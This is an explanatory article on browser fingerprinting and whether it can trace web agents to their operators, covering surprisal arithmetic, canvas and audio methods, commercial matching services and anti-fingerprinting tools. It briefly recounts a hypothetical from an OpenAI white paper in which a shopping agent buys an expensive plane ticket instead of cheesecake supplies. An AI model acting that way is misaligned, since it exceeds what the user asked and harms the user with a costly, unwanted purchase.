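# Browser fingerprinting as a way to trace web agents to their operators

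## What is browser fingerprinting, and what would it have to show about an agent?

Browser fingerprinting is a way for a website to recognise a visitor by the combined technical traits of the browser, device and connection. Most of these traits are ordinary, such as screen size, time zone, browser version and list of fonts. Their combination can be rare enough to distinguish one browser from a very large number of others, without a login or a file on the visitor's machine. W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025), guidance from the organisation that publishes web standards, defines fingerprinting as a site's capability "to identify or re-identify" a visiting user, browser or device.

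Re-identifying a browser means recognizing it from an earlier visit, whereas identifying a user means finding out who they are. Re-identification is enough to build a profile of a site's visitor, but holding someone responsible for damage requires a name. That damage may now come from software that browses by itself on someone's instructions.

### What a site sees

To fetch a page, a browser opens a connection, which gives the site a network (IP) address to reply to. If the connection is encrypted, the browser also sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. The site can compute a signature from that list, called the TLS fingerprint, before any code on the page has run. The browser then sends the request, whose headers are short lines of text that give the browser's name and version (the user-agent string), the languages the user prefers, and the formats and compression methods the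 browser accepts. Session Context's demonstration page *What this page learned about you* lists what a site receives even from a visitor with scripts turned off, including the network address, the HTTP version and the accepted formats. W3C calls using such information passive fingerprinting.

Active fingerprinting needs a script on the page. The script can read the window size and time zone, check which fonts the machine has, measure how fast the machine performs a calculation, or draw a picture and examine how the graphics hardware rendered it. Because this code runs on the visitor's machine, the browser or a researcher may be able to detect it, which isn't possible with passive fingerprinting.

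Sites usually recognise a returning visitor by a cookie, a small piece of text that the site gives the browser to store and send back on later visits. If the user deletes it, the next visit looks like a first one. A fingerprint leaves nothing on the machine to delete, because the site computes it on each visit from traits the browser exposes anyway and compares it with its own records. Eckersley, in *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?*, the study that established the method, likened a distinctive fingerprint to a cookie that the user cannot delete without changing the browser's configuration enough to break the fingerprint. W3C warns that neither clearing cookies nor using a VPN, which hides the user's network address, stops a site from connecting two visits. Fingerprints change as browsers update, so a site often has to judge whether a new fingerprint is a slightly changed version of an old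 one.

### Surprisal and the anonymity set

How far a trait narrows the field depends on how rare its value is. The standard measure is surprisal, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

Here p is the share of browsers with the given value. If one browser in eight reports a certain screen size, p is 1/8 and that value carries 3 bits, because halving a group three times leaves an eighth of it. Bits from independent traits add up. If one browser in four reports a certain value for an independent trait, that value carries 2 bits, so the two values together carry 5 bits and one browser in 32 has both. A combination that carries 20 bits is shared by about one browser in a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

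Visitors who share a fingerprint form an anonymity set, because the site cannot tell them apart by fingerprint alone. On a site with eight million visitors, a 20-bit fingerprint leaves a set of about eight. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines the set from the standpoint of a particular observer. An observer who knows something else about the visitor faces a smaller set. Eckersley estimated that 15 to 20 bits would almost always identify a single browser if the site also knew its IP address, or even just which network it came from.

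Traits that go together add less than their separate bits suggest. In a primer on the arithmetic, EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, takes the case of a birthday, which carries 8.51 bits, and a star sign, which carries 3.58. Anyone who knows the birthday already knows the sign, so the sign adds nothing. Anyone who knows only that the birth fell in December learns 1.63 bits from "Capricorn". The rule is to measure the new value's share among the browsers that already match, instead of among all browsers:

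extra surprisal = −log₂ P(new value, given the values already known)

Browser traits overlap in much the same way. Session Context adds up the bits that Laperdrix, Rudametkin and Baudry measured for 14 traits in 2016 and gets 63, enough to single out one browser in 7 quintillion. About 33 bits would single out one person on Earth. Session Context gives the total as a warning against adding bits from overlapping traits, since a machine with a high-resolution Apple screen will probably report Apple fonts and an Apple graphics chip too.

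### Web agents, local and cloud

A web agent is software in which a language model decides what to click, type and open in a browser to carry out a task. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives the instruction and a view of the current page, which may be a screenshot or the page's underlying structure, and picks an action. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to the browser, turns that decision into clicks and keystrokes. The changed page then goes back to the model.

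Web agents usually use an ordinary browser, which makes them harder to spot than many older bots. When Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot loaded AmIUnique's *My Fingerprint*, a research page that shows visitors their own traits, its user-agent string contained its name and a contact address at Anthropic. Many web agents instead drive a browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that their user-agent strings are generic. A site cannot use those strings to tell the agents from human visitors.

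Nearly everything in an agent's browser fingerprint describes the browser and the machine it runs on, so whose machine it is matters a good deal when tracing the agent to its operator. The model and the harness show mainly in how and when the agent types, scrolls and clicks, which is called a behavioural fingerprint.

A local agent works in a browser on the user's own machine. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes one such agent, an extension that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms in the user's copy of Chrome. A site it visits gets the user's screen size and fonts, and very likely a home or office network address. "Local" refers only to the browser, since the session that directs it can run on remote servers.

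A cloud agent works in a browser on servers run by the provider or a hosting company. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a separate remote computer, with its own cookies and signed-in sessions. It uses none of the cookies, extensions or logins in the customer's personal browser, and it can keep working after the customer closes their laptop. A site that fingerprints this browser therefore gets details of OpenAI's machine and not of the customer's screen or fonts.

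### The parties behind an agent

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable. The company that built the assistant could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have done the buying themselves, and the airline could have required human consent. Each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it.

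Leaving aside the airline, which is the site in this story, four parties might have to answer for what an agent does:

- The model developer trains the language model.
- The agent provider builds the product around the model, including the harness and, for many cloud agents, the remote machines.
- The deployer is the business or person that puts the product to work for its own ends, such as a travel firm that sets agents to check fares.
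- The user gives the instruction. That may be an employee of the travel firm or someone at home.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both train models and sell agents. Here, "provider" means a company that supplies the agent product or the model, and "operator" means the person or organisation that sets the agent running and can be held accountable for what it does. If a firm runs the agent, the firm is the operator, even if an employee typed the instruction. If a private person runs it on their own account, they are the deployer, the user and the operator. These definitions do not determine legal liability. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more of the responsibility for it, while the app's developer might bear more if the same agent is a consumer product.

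Other documents use these terms differently. For Shavit and colleagues, the "system deployer" is the party that builds and runs the product, which is close to what "agent provider" means here. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the businesses and developers who build on Anthropic's platform "operators" and the people who interact with what they build "users". In the EU's AI Act, "operator" covers providers, manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private person who sends an agent shopping is generally not an operator under the Act, but is the operator in the sense used here.

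### Four questions about a visitor

Suppose the airline has a different complaint. Some visitor puts seats on hold every night, never pays, and leaves no name. The airline has four things to find out, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Is this an agent?
2. Which product or model is it?
3. Is it the same one as before?
4. Who answers for it?

The airline might conclude that it is dealing with an agent if text appears in its forms all at once instead of letter by letter. That alone does not identify the product, because three of the seven products that Wang and colleagues tested pasted their text in.

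Identifying the agent product is different from identifying the model. Kang and colleagues ran three open-source agent systems on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and such systems can often work with models from several companies. They ask in their title whose agent it is and call their result attribution, but their classifier identifies the agent system, not who runs it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser signs its requests with a cryptographic key so that a site can verify that they come from ChatGPT. An airline that checked the signature would know for certain that a ChatGPT browser was on its site, but not which customer had sent it.

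Knowing the product's name does not help the airline tell one night's visitor from another's, as the surprisal formula shows. Suppose a provider runs all its customers' agents on identical machines. The fingerprint of those machines may be very rare on the web as a whole, and so carry many bits. But once the airline knows the product, every browser that still matches has that same fingerprint. The conditional share is then 1, so the fingerprint adds −log₂(1), or zero, bits about the customer. Real cloud machines may vary, but a variation helps only if it follows the customer from one session to the next.

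With a local agent, the airline's position is nearly the reverse. Ordinary fingerprinting may link the visits quite well even if the airline never learns that an agent was involved, so the order of difficulty does not always hold. Fingerprinting links visits by browser, so if the owner looked up fares by hand on Monday and sent an agent on Tuesday, both visits can carry the same fingerprint, and only behaviour would separate them.

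Linking alone does not yield a name. Cooper and colleagues define linking as telling whether two items are related, and identification as tying information to a particular individual. More bits do not identify anyone, because bits measure how few other browsers share a fingerprint, and even a browser with a unique fingerprint can belong to someone the site cannot name. According to W3C, identification happens when the site, or someone it shares data with, matches the fingerprint to identifying information such as an email address, perhaps from an earlier visit on which the same browser logged in. The name may be that of the machine's owner, who need not be the person or firm that started the agent.

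A fingerprint could lead the airline to an operator only if it stayed recognisable across that operator's visits, differed from the fingerprints of other operators who use the same product, and matched a record that names the operator. A local agent's browser may well meet the first two conditions, since it shows its owner's fonts, screen and settings. A cloud agent's browser shows those of the provider's machines instead, and the record that connects a session to a customer is probably in the provider's account system, where the airline can't see it.

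## How does a site recognise a returning browser?

An airline's site can use a fingerprint to recognise last night's visitor if the fingerprint's traits differ a lot between browsers and change little in any one browser from night to night. Many traits meet only one of these conditions.

### The connection and the headers

The site first receives the traits in the TLS fingerprint, which can cover protocol versions, optional extensions and encryption methods. If the browser then uses HTTP/2, a common version of the protocol for requesting pages, it also sends settings such as how much data it will accept before the server has to pause. Browsers from different makers use different settings and send some headers in a different order.

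These connection details depend on the software, so two people with the same version of Chrome send nearly identical ones. They therefore distinguish Chrome users poorly. They are more useful for detecting a program that sends a Chrome user-agent string but opens connections differently from Chrome.

The headers reveal somewhat more about the individual browser. In December 2023, 8,400 people in the United States agreed to share their browser traits for a study by Berke, Bacis and colleagues (2024), *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* The study gives the entropy of each trait, which is the surprisal of its values averaged over all the browsers in the sample:

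entropy = −Σ p · log₂(p)

The sum runs over the values of the trait, and p is the share of browsers with each value. A trait with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. The time zone had 2.1 bits, about what one would expect in a country where most people live in one of four zones. The user-agent string had 4.6 bits and the list of preferred languages had 1.7, and a server gets both in the headers.

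A site that uses several layers also has to work out which records belong to the same visit. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, a 2026 study of web agents, combines network packets, server logs and script-collected fingerprints. It pairs a fingerprint with a log entry if the two share an IP address, a user-agent string and a cookie, and fall within the same two-minute window.

### Values that a script can read

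Scripts provide most of the detail. These are some of the traits that Berke and colleagues measured, with the header values for comparison:

| Trait | Different values seen | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the graphics chip | 654 | 6.8 |
| Screen resolution | 572 | 5.5 |
| User-agent string | 434 | 4.6 |
| Number of processor cores | 24 | 2.3 |
| Time zone | 49 | 2.1 |
| Preferred languages | 264 | 1.7 |
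| Device memory | 7 | 1.6 |
| Touch points the screen supports | 11 | 1.5 |
| Colour depth | 3 | 0.6 |
| All 13 traits together | 5,973 | 12.1 |

The separate entropies of the 13 traits add up to about 33 bits, but the combined fingerprint has only 12.1 bits. Part of the gap comes from overlap between traits, and the rest from the size of the sample. The entropy of a sample of 8,400 browsers cannot exceed log₂(8,400), or about 13 bits, however detailed the fingerprint.

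Fonts take more work, because a script usually has to test for them one at a time. The script has the browser display text in a named font, then measures the text's width and height. If the machine lacks the font, the browser substitutes another and the dimensions usually change. The test can fail when two fonts have identical dimensions, as Times New Roman and Tinos do. In *Hiding in the Crowd*, Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry (2018) avoided this problem by testing each of 66 fonts against three substitutes, which made 198 tests per visitor. Berke and colleagues collected fonts but left them out of their analysis, because browsers had begun to return standard or random values for them.

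### Why two machines draw the same picture differently

A canvas is an area of a web page on which a script can draw. Canvas fingerprinting uses it for a picture that the visitor normally never sees:

1. The script tells the browser what to draw. Gómez-Boix and colleagues used two lines of Swedish text, some emoji, plotted sine and cosine curves, and overlapping ellipses of varying transparency. They asked for one of the lines in a font that does not exist, so that each browser had to fall back on a font of its own.
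2. The browser, the operating system and the graphics hardware turn the instructions into pixels. The edge of a letter is a curve that cuts across pixels, so the software has to choose a shade for each pixel that the letter only partly covers. This is anti-aliasing. Some systems also adjust the red, green and blue parts of a pixel separately to make text look sharper. Different systems use different formulas for these steps, and they also differ in their emoji and in how they blend transparent colours.
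3. The script reads the finished pixels back as data.
4. It reduces the data to a hash, a short code computed from the whole picture. Storing an image for every visitor would be expensive, as PPC Land's *Explaining canvas fingerprinting* points out.

Two pictures that look the same to a person can differ in the colour of a few pixels along an edge, which is enough to give them different hashes. The same machine follows the same steps on each visit, so it produces the same pixels until an update to the browser, a driver or a font changes the picture. Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2025), in *Canvassing the Fingerprinters*, saw both effects when they visited thousands of sites with an Intel computer running Linux and again with an Apple laptop. The two machines drew a given site's canvas differently, but sites whose pictures matched one another on the Intel machine also matched one another on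 the Apple one.

WebGL, which lets a page draw three-dimensional scenes, allows the same trick with the graphics chip. It can also reveal the chip's name, the most informative single trait in Berke and colleagues' data. A newer interface, WebGPU, lets a page run general calculations on the chip. In *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 1,095 records from volunteers' browsers, and each had a different WebGPU signature. But a returning browser's signature often didn't exactly match its earlier one, so the method is better at telling browsers apart than at recognising them. Few sites seem to be using it so far. In the same study, a crawl of 10,000 popular sites found 56 page loads that accessed WebGPU, mostly to check whether it was available.

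Audio fingerprinting works much like canvas fingerprinting. A script generates a sound signal, has the browser process it, and measures tiny differences in the output that depend on the processor, sound hardware, drivers and browser. In August 2026 a developer noticed that Bluetooth headphones would not switch from a computer to a phone while the shopping site AliExpress was open in a tab. According to TechSpot's *AliExpress was silently running audio in your browser* (2026), the cause was apparently a script that processed audio at zero volume. The site's code also used the results for fingerprinting.

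### How many sites do this?

In a 2025 study, Luo and colleagues used a crawler to load the homepages of the 20,000 most popular sites and of 20,000 others picked at random from the rest of the top million. The crawler recorded every canvas that a script drew and read back, and the researchers filtered out those with an innocent purpose, such as checking whether the browser can display emoji. Of the sites that loaded, 12.7% of the popular ones and 9.9% of the others used canvases to fingerprint the crawler.

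The true figures are probably higher, because the crawler never went past the homepage or logged in. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) followed 30 people for ten weeks as they browsed 3,000 leading sites, and found that automated crawls missed 45% of the fingerprinting sites they visited. Some scripts ran only after the user logged in or took a particular action.

Much of this fingerprinting is there for security. The most common script Luo and colleagues found, on 485 popular sites, belongs to a bot-detection product from Akamai, a large hosting company. FingerprintJS, a free library, was close behind with 462 sites, only 23 of which used its maker's paid service. Canvas scripts can follow a browser from one site to another only if both sites use the same test picture, and the most common picture appeared on about 3% of the popular sites. A site like the airline's can use fingerprints to recognise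 its own returning visitors, but canvas scripts alone would give it little information about which other sites they visit.

### How many browsers are unique?

In Eckersley's 2010 study, 83.6% of the 470,161 browsers that visited his test site in under three weeks had a unique fingerprint, as did 94.2% of those with the Flash or Java plug-in. Most visitors had heard of the site through technology news and social media. He said they represented people who pay attention to privacy. Such people may well have unusual browsers, which would make these percentages higher than for browsers in general.

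To study an ordinary audience, Gómez-Boix and colleagues put a fingerprinting script on the weather page and a political news page of one of the 15 most visited French websites. In six months they collected 2,067,942 fingerprints from visitors who had accepted cookies, and only 33.6% were unique. The share was 35.7% for desktop and laptop computers and 18.5% for phones and other mobile devices, which come in standard models and give users less freedom to change the software. About 59% of the mobile fingerprints were in anonymity sets (groups of identical fingerprints) with more than 50 members, compared with 8% for computers. The largest mobile set had 13,241 members.

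A browser that shares its fingerprint with many others can still become identifiable. Gómez-Boix and colleagues found that a shared fingerprint would very probably become unique if some of its traits changed.

Of the 8,400 American browsers of 2023, 60.2% were unique, which falls between the earlier figures. The rise since the French study doesn't mean that fingerprinting had become more powerful. The French sample was almost 250 times larger, and the unique share tends to fall as a sample grows, because each added browser is another chance of a match. The studies also used different lists of traits. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, describes it as still unclear whether any of the published uniqueness figures carry over to other devices, other populations or real browsing. In Berke and colleagues' data, the risk of being recognised rose with age and fell with income.

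Browser makers have also been removing some of the variety. Firefox now reports standard values for processor cores, screen size and touch input, which cut the share of its users who look unique from roughly 35% to 20%, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025). These protections came first to private windows and the strict tracking setting (Mozilla, *Firefox expands fingerprint protections*). In 2026, Firefox 151 made canvas and two other traits more uniform by default, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) expected this to further reduce the share of unique users on Macs by more than 20%. These are Mozilla's own figures and cover only Firefox.

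### When the fingerprint changes

A unique fingerprint is of little use to the airline if it changes from one day to the next. The simplest way to compare fingerprints is to combine all the traits into a single hash and look for the same hash in the records. This is fast, and a script can do it inside the visitor's browser. But the site can't tell from two hashes how similar their inputs were. If only the Chrome version changes, the new hash is completely different, and the site doesn't recognise the browser.

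Such changes are frequent. *FP-Stalker* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) analysed 98,598 fingerprints collected from 1,905 browsers over two years. Half of the browsers' fingerprints changed within five days, and 80% within ten. In the median browser, the user-agent string stayed the same for about 40 days and the canvas for about 290, while the screen resolution never changed. In the least stable tenth of browsers, however, the resolution changed within about three days, perhaps because people plugged laptops into different monitors.

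Vastel and colleagues therefore replaced the single hash with rules for deciding whether a new fingerprint is a later version of a stored one:

1. The operating system, platform and browser family must be the same, and the browser version must be the same or newer.
2. The canvas and several other stable traits must match exactly.
3. The user-agent string and some headers may differ a little, as long as their similarity stays above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.
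4. Screen resolution and time zone may change.
5. No more than two traits may change in all.

If a stored fingerprint passes, the program links the new visit to that browser. If none passes, or too many similar ones do, it treats the visitor as new. A second version of the program keeps only the strict rules and replaces the others with a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the results of many decision trees. The model estimates the probability that each remaining stored fingerprint came from the same browser as the new one, based on a similarity score for each trait and the number of traits that changed.

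The second version tracked browsers for about ten days longer on average. *FP-Stalker* could track a browser for 54 days on average, and 26% of browsers for more than 100 days. Its task was easier than a big site's would be, because it was choosing among fewer than 2,000 browsers. With millions of browsers on record, many more stored fingerprints would look like plausible earlier versions of any given fingerprint.

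### Tests of a commercial service

Approximate matching needs the traits themselves, so commercial services often have the script send these to a server. *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting* (Luo, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) looked at eight popular services and found that six do this. The server can compare the traits with records from many earlier visits, and can also use cookies and IP addresses.

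To see how such a service makes its decisions, Luo and colleagues became customers of Fingerprint Pro, the paid product from the makers of FingerprintJS. It gives its customers a "visitor identifier" for each visit, a code that should stay the same when the same browser returns. The researchers put its script on their own site, visited with a browser extension that could fake almost any trait, and watched which changes led to a new identifier.

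The first experiment consisted of 2,000 visits with 2,000 synthetic browsers, half of them Chrome on a Mac and half Chrome on Windows. A generator gave them realistic combinations of traits based on statistics about real users. The free FingerprintJS library, which relies on an exact hash, told all 2,000 apart. Fingerprint Pro gave a distinct identifier to only 66.7% of the Mac browsers and 76.2% of the Windows ones. The rest shared identifiers, most often in pairs.

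The paired browsers always had the same colour depth and number of processor cores, but they often differed in window size and browser version, which can easily change on a single machine. So the service seems to accept merging some browsers by mistake in order to keep recognising visitors whose browsers have updated. If the synthetic browsers had been real ones, the service would have confused more than a quarter of them with somebody else's. The real error rate may be lower, because real visitors come from many more networks than the researchers could use.

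In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues changed one trait at a time. They created a browser that the service had not seen before and noted its identifier. They cleared the cookies, changed the trait, and immediately visited again. They then restored the original value to check that the original identifier came back. They did this for 26 traits, in Chrome and Edge on both Mac and Windows, and the results were the same in all four combinations.

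Thirteen of the 26 traits could change without affecting the identifier. These included the canvas, fonts and plug-ins, which earlier studies had ranked among the most distinctive traits. Luo and colleagues suggest that the service may discount these traits because privacy tools alter them so often. Four of the other changes, such as claiming a different operating system, produced a new identifier but also a warning that someone had tampered with the browser. Changing the language header made the service report a bot.

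They then repeated the tests with a new IP address, and again with a switch from a normal to a private window:

| Trait changed | Same address | New address | Switch to private window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen resolution, browser version, plug-ins, audio, device memory | recognised | recognised | recognised |
| Canvas, list of fonts, WebGL number precision | recognised | new visitor | recognised |
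| Name of graphics chip, WebGL extensions, results of maths functions | new visitor | new visitor | recognised |
| Colour depth, number of processor cores | new visitor | new visitor | new visitor |

The service evidently uses the IP address to support a match. It still recognises a browser whose canvas has changed if the address is the same, but not if the address is new too. Moving to a neighbouring address, within the same block of 256, made no difference. The private-window column is more surprising, since people open such windows to avoid being recognised. The service detects the switch to a private window and then tolerates more changes, probably because some browsers deliberately alter their traits in private mode.

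Cookies outweighed all other signals. Fingerprint Pro's script stores two, which last for a year. When Luo and colleagues kept these cookies but changed the browser, operating system and IP address together, the service reported tampering but still returned the old identifier. As long as the cookies survive, the service hardly needs the fingerprint, and it can use those visits to learn how fingerprints change over time. A local agent that works in its owner's everyday browser also uses the cookies stored there.

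Luo and colleagues note several limits to these results. They studied one company's service, and others may use different methods. They could see the identifiers but not the model that produced them. Because they changed only one trait at a time, two changes that are harmless separately might still produce a new identifier together. They also always returned immediately, and a service may treat a gap of three weeks differently from one of three seconds. This matters for the airline, whose visitor stays away for a day at a time. The study also tested several privacy tools, some of which defeated the service.

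### What a match is worth

When the airline's system reports a returning visitor, it is making an estimate. If four browsers in its records match tonight's fingerprint equally well and the airline has no other evidence, each has at most a one-in-four chance of being the visitor's. A familiar IP address or an old cookie can make one of them much more likely.

Even a perfect match may come from a different machine. Criminals who steal passwords also collect the victims' browser fingerprints and load them into browsers that imitate the originals. *Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) describes one marketplace, Genesis Market, that traded more than 80 million stolen profiles before the FBI closed it in 2023. When someone logs in, a financial company can compare the browser with those the account has used before, and the researchers wanted to help one such company catch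 imitations.

In that situation the company already has the customer's name from the account. The fingerprint only helps show whether the person logging in is likely to be that customer. The airline's visitor never logs in, so the airline gets only a code and a probability that this is the browser that held the seats last night.

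## Why can randomising a fingerprint make a browser easier to identify?

Some browsers are designed to prevent sites from recognising them, and they do this by altering the values that a script reads. Uniformity gives many browsers the same values, so that a site cannot tell them apart. Other browsers use randomisation, which adds noise to the values so that a site cannot tell it has seen the browser before. Either method can defeat a site that only compares exact hashes, but some privacy tools have made their users easier to identify than they would have been with no protection.

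### Making browsers look alike

Tor Browser reports the same values for a wide range of traits, whatever machine it runs on. *SoK* calls it the reference implementation for resisting fingerprinting. It also sends its traffic through the Tor network, a chain of relays that hides the user's IP address. Mullvad Browser offers the same protections against fingerprinting to people who don't want to use the Tor network. Firefox has a similar optional mode, resistFingerprinting, which reports standard values for traits such as the number of processor cores and stops scripts from reading a canvas back.

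If every copy of Tor Browser had the same fingerprint, the airline could learn that a visitor uses Tor Browser, but not which of its many users they are. The protection depends on how many other people use the same browser.

The drawback is that some sites rely on the real values. According to an open 2026 report in Mozilla's bug tracker, the substitute name that Firefox gives sites for the graphics chip caused a problem with Google Maps. A developer who tried a few other sites found two more that behaved differently because of the name. One of these, a 3D modelling site, was checking for a particular chip with a known bug. The developer considered turning the protection off for Google's site, or changing the name to something as plain as "Mozilla".

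### Making one browser look different each time

Brave, a privacy-oriented browser built on Chromium, adopted randomisation in 2020 with a technique it calls farbling. Brave's *Fingerprinting defenses 2.0* says that defences which make users look similar often break websites, and that the new defences would instead "try to make everyone look different, to each website, for each session".

On a canvas, the browser draws the picture normally, then adds noise by changing a few bits of the data when a script reads the pixels back. *Visual Demonstration of Canvas Anti-Fingerprinting* lets visitors compare the original with what a script gets. The difference can be too small to see, but it changes the hash. The noise stays the same on one site during one session, but changes when the user visits another site or starts a new session.

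A farbled browser may well have a unique fingerprint on any given night. That alone does no harm, because the fingerprint will be different the next night and the airline will have nothing to match it with. Randomisation therefore protects against linking even without a large anonymity set, provided that the site can't filter out the noise.

Firefox and Safari later adopted similar noise, according to *SoK*, and most protected browsers now combine the two methods:

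| Browser or setting | Made uniform or withheld | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Tor Browser | A wide range of traits | – |
| Firefox, resistFingerprinting | Screen, hardware and timing values; canvas reading blocked | – |
| Firefox, strict tracking setting | Fonts, results of maths functions, processor cores, screen size | Canvas |
| Brave 1.93 | Name of graphics chip; WebGPU hardware details | Canvas, audio, plug-ins, list of WebGL extensions |
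| Safari, private windows | Fonts, plug-ins, user-agent string | Canvas, WebGL, audio |

Browsers are still changing which details they randomise and which they make uniform. Firefox 151, for example, has a more uniform canvas. Brave used to randomise the name of the graphics chip, but from version 1.93 it gives sites the same generic name for all its users. Its developers had run a small crawl of leading websites and found that most sites that read such details used them only for fingerprinting. The same version started to randomise the list of WebGL extensions, according to Thurrott's *Brave Adds Protections Against GPU Fingerprinting*.

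*SoK* concludes that browser makers have generally settled on randomisation rather than uniformity because it is easier to deploy. Uniformity makes users look alike as long as they all report the same values, whereas randomisation only varies each user's fingerprint, so a patient tracker can still look for whatever stays constant.

### A rare tool marks its user

Eckersley wrote in 2010 that many measures against fingerprinting "are themselves distinctive unless a lot of other people also take them".

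One of his examples was the Flash blocker. Flash was a plug-in that could give a site the full list of fonts on a machine. A browser with a Flash blocker still reported that Flash was installed but returned no fonts, and very few other browsers showed that combination. Fingerprints from browsers with a Flash blocker averaged 18.7 bits of surprisal. The maximum possible in his sample was about 18.8, so most of these fingerprints must have been unique.

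Eckersley also found a small group of people whose user-agent strings contained "Privoxy", the name of a privacy tool. Those strings alone carried an average of 15.5 bits of identifying information, equivalent to a string shared by about ten browsers in the whole sample. Seven people used Browzar, a browser advertised as private, and all seven had unique fingerprints.

Suppose a site has a million visitors, and one of them has an ordinary laptop with a fingerprint that 500 visitors share. She installs an extension that hides her canvas, fonts and graphics chip. The site can detect the extension, which one visitor in 2,000 uses, so she is now in a different group of 500. But the site can still read traits the extension doesn't hide, such as her time zone, languages and screen size. If only one in 100 of the extension's users matches her on these traits, her group shrinks to 5.

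In bits, what the site knows about her is now

−log₂(share of visitors who use the tool) − log₂(share of those users who match her on the unprotected traits)

which is 11 + 6.6, or 17.6 bits. Without the extension it was 11.

The result depends heavily on how many people use the extension, which traits it hides, and how common the user's machine was. If one visitor in 20 used the extension, it would have 50,000 users on the site, and the same hundredfold division would leave her in a group of 500, as before. If it had only its original 500 users but also hid the remaining traits, all 500 would look the same. If her laptop had been unique, going from a group of one to a group of five would be an improvement. A rare tool reduces privacy most for people with ordinary machines, who needed it least.

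Eckersley noted two exceptions. The developers of TorButton, an extension for using Firefox with the Tor network, had put a lot of thought into resisting fingerprinting. NoScript, which blocks scripts, seemed to make browsers less distinctive because sites can then read far fewer traits.

### Altered values that contradict the others

A site can detect a tool that does not identify itself if the values it changes are inconsistent with those it leaves alone. Eckersley found 378 browsers that identified themselves as iPhones but had Flash, which the iPhone did not support.

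The researchers behind *FP-Stalker* turned this kind of observation into a systematic test. Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues (2018), in *FP-Scanner*, check a fingerprint for contradictions of four kinds:

- **Operating system.** If the user-agent string claims Windows, then plug-in files should end in .dll, the fonts should include some that come with Windows, and the name of the graphics chip should have the form that Windows browsers report.
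- **Browser.** Different browsers respond to the same mistake in a script with different error messages. The text of one built-in function is 33 characters long in Chrome, 37 in Firefox and Safari, and 39 in Internet Explorer.
- **Device.** A phone should support touch. Its motion sensor should also show a value slightly different from zero, even when the phone is lying on a table.
- **Canvas.** The script specifies a transparent background and a certain shade of orange. If few pixels have exactly that shade and many are very close to it, something has probably added noise.

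Vastel and colleagues tested this on 147 fingerprints. Ten came from unprotected browsers, and the rest from browsers with one of seven kinds of protection, including Brave, Firefox's own protection, canvas extensions and tools that fake the user-agent string. *FP-Scanner* classified all 147 correctly. The consistency tests in an open-source fingerprinting library and in a commercial script got 45% right, and they missed every canvas tool.

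When a tool faked the browser or operating system, *FP-Scanner* also used traits that are harder to fake to identify the real one, choosing the operating system by majority vote. It always identified the correct browser family and operating system family, but not the exact browser version, and often not the version of Windows.

The program scored perfectly on 147 fingerprints, but the sample included only ten unprotected browsers, too few to show how often it would wrongly flag an ordinary visitor as faking. Some of its tests stopped working during the study because Firefox no longer let sites see which version of Windows it was running on. The canvas test needs the actual pixels to check for odd shades of orange, but Fingerprint Pro, the service that Luo and colleagues studied, sends only a hash of the canvas to its server.

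Still, *SoK* reports that comparisons of these defences have consistently found detectable signatures. It lists as an open problem whether anyone can design noise that is provably indistinguishable from the natural variation among devices. The same kind of test is useful against bots, many of which now alter their fingerprints to avoid detection. In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues (2024) set up a website to attract such bots and looked for inconsistencies in their fingerprints.

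A tool can avoid contradictions by changing the machine itself, not just what it reports. Vastel and colleagues describe a research tool, Blink, which assembles virtual machines with different fonts, plug-ins and browsers. The fingerprint changes each time, but every value in it is true. They left Blink out of their experiment, which covered only tools they could still obtain and run.

### Noise that a site can remove

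Noise is easy to remove if the browser generates it afresh each time a script reads a value. Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 120, and the browser adds a random whole number between −2 and 2 to every reading. A single reading could be anything from 118 to 122. But a script can draw the same picture many times and take the average. The typical error of that average is

σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, here about 1.4, and n is the number of readings. After 100 readings the error is about 0.14, so rounding to the nearest whole number will almost always give 120. If the script does this for every pixel, it recovers the original picture and therefore the original hash. Fresh noise also gives itself away, since an unprotected browser that draws the same picture twice should get the same result.

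A browser can prevent a site from averaging out the noise by keeping the noise constant for a while. FPRandom, a modified version of Firefox that Vastel and colleagues tested, has one mode that adds new noise at every reading and another that keeps the same noise for the whole session. In the second mode, a site that draws the picture a hundred times gets the same altered picture each time, so averaging doesn't remove the noise. The site could still collect one reading from each of many sessions, but it would first have to know that they all came from the same browser, and a site that already knew that would have little need for the canvas.

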